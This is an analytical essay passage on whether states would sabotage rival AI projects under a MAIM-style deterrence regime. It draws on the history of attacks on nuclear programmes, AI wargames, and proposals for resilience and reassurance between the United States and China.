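In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. All three conditions applied to the United States and China in 1964. These conditions help explain why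 Washington considered an attack, but they do not alone explain why it decided against one.

Great powers have attacked one another's nuclear programs while at war. In 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at a plant in occupied Norway that was producing heavy water for German nuclear research. Peacetime attacks are a better test of MAIM, because MAIM is meant to prevent war.

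Governments have considered attacking the nuclear programs of at least eight countries they were not already fighting: the Soviet Union, China, Israel, Iraq, Pakistan, North Korea, Syria and Iran. Rivals attacked the programs of Iraq, Syria and Iran. Neither of the two great powers, the Soviet Union and China, was attacked. This fits the hypothesis, but if rivals had picked three of the eight targets at random, they would still have spared both great powers about 36 percent of the time.

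The ability to hit back seems to have mattered more than great-power status in deterring preventive attacks. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site in 1994 but did not, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. The United States and China can both hit back, so the record still gives little reason to expect either to bomb the other's data centers.

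The nuclear record also offers little encouragement that MAIM could work through the threat of attack alone. The Soviet Union and China built their bombs despite the risk of attack, and Iraq and Syria took the same risk and lost their reactors. Iran may be the best counterexample, since it stopped short of building a weapon for many years, possibly in part because it feared an attack. But it kept enriching uranium during those years, and its rivals eventually attacked anyway.

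### What happens in tabletop exercises

No great power is known to have attacked another's AI project, so researchers have asked people to act out such a rivalry. MIRI's Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but in the games he had seen, which he calls a limited sample, espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes had not yet stopped AI development.

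Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The game's developers also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed progress without stopping it, and made the rivalry less stable.

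*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants advised an imaginary American president who had learned that China was starting a $200 billion project to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted government support. Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, even if these could upset relations with China. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players therefore disagreed about the technology as much as about strategy, and more intelligence about China would have settled only part of the argument.

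League and Dawson warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. If ten independent games all ended with AI development continuing, the true share of games in which sabotage stops it could still be as high as 26 percent. Running more games would not show how long real sabotage, such as a cyberattack, would delay a developer, because the games' designers and referees decide the length of the delay.

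League and Dawson also say that games strongly bias players toward action. This makes the attacks in the AI games weaker evidence of what governments would do, and the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that Pauly found in Cold War games somewhat stronger evidence.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

Other strategies also assume that no world state will manage the arrival of advanced AI, but they aim to prevent attacks on AI projects instead of threatening them. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller writes that a state can do this by making an attack likely to fail, threatening to punish it, or using reassurance and rewards to make the potential attacker prefer the status quo. Punishment is difficult when the victim of covert sabotage cannot prove who did it.

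The earlier example of a state deciding whether to attack a rival's project shows how the other two would work. Domination by the rival counted as a loss of 500, and the risk of nuclear war gave an attack an expected loss of 200. If d is the chance that the rival will otherwise dominate it, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, attacking makes sense only when

s × d × 500 > 200

The earlier 40 percent threshold for d applies only if the attack is certain to work. If the rival spreads out and protects its data centers, so that the attack's chance of success, s, falls to 50 percent, d must exceed 80 percent to justify attacking. If s is 40 percent or lower, attacking never makes sense. Reassurance lowers d instead. Suppose the state thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of gaining the power to dominate it, and a 90 percent chance of using that power if it does. Then d is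 54 percent, and an attack that is certain to work looks worthwhile. If the rival's promises reduce the second figure to 60 percent, d falls to 36 percent and the state should wait, even though it still thinks the rival would probably abuse such power.

### Rideout and resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to keep American options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilized the superpower rivalry, and the closest parallel to their strategy is the secure second strike.

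Rideout's main weakness is that it does not change the pace of development. Protected data centers would not help control an unsafe system. The countermeasures could also alarm a rival, much as missile defenses did during the Cold War.

Mazarr calls his own proposal "Resilient Equilibrium." Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr puts most weight on resilience, which includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, and compares it to the guaranteed retaliation that kept the nuclear peace.

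The comparison is imperfect because the superpowers protected their means of retaliation, whereas a protected AI project may itself be what the rival fears. If Chinese leaders thought an American project was close to superintelligence, they might attack before the new protections were ready. Schelling saw the same danger in missile defenses. Hidden facilities would also make any later agreement harder to verify.

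Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a balance based on threats of sabotage would stay stable only if AI projects were highly visible and easy to sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a system but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and disable it. A country that follows Mazarr's advice makes both conditions harder to meet.

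Mazarr expects gradual progress to calm fears of sudden defeat and reports that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. But they point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic makes it riskier to assume that everyone will keep seeing progress as gradual.

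Game theory does not settle whether states would keep a promise not to attack. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would give them the most economic growth but the main equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends on assumed payoffs that nobody has measured.

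### Reassuring a rival that one will not dominate it

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. As a precedent, they note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war. They argue that reassuring other countries is in America's own interest because it makes a preventive war against the United States less likely.

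They divide the measures into two kinds. Costly signals are actions that would harm a government with aggressive plans, such as a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. "Foreclosure guarantees" would make domination very difficult or impossible even for a government that later wanted it. Some measures are fairly ordinary, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide an AI model's behavior, while others depend on technology that does not exist yet.

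Patell and Guest identify two problems with promises. First, the stakes may change. The United States might lose some trade and goodwill by breaking a promise, but that would hardly matter to a government that had gained lasting dominance, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Second, governments change. Barack Obama's administration agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program in 2015, and Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement three years later. Chinese leaders would have reason to remember this if an American president promised restraint on behalf of later ones.

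They accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it. They think partial reassurance may be enough, because real governments would be unsure about both. The promises might also need to last only until the rival caught up. This seems right, but it implies that restraint is most useful when the danger is moderate and least useful when the rival is most afraid.

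Private companies complicate matters because rival states may not see them as private. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. An American government that promised restraint might therefore have to answer for companies it did not control.

A sincere attempt to reassure a rival can alarm it instead. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese players were deeply alarmed, because they thought the carrier's new position was ideal for launching an attack and harder for them to hit. A government that moved its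 AI data centers to remote, well-protected sites to make a war less likely could be misunderstood in the same way.
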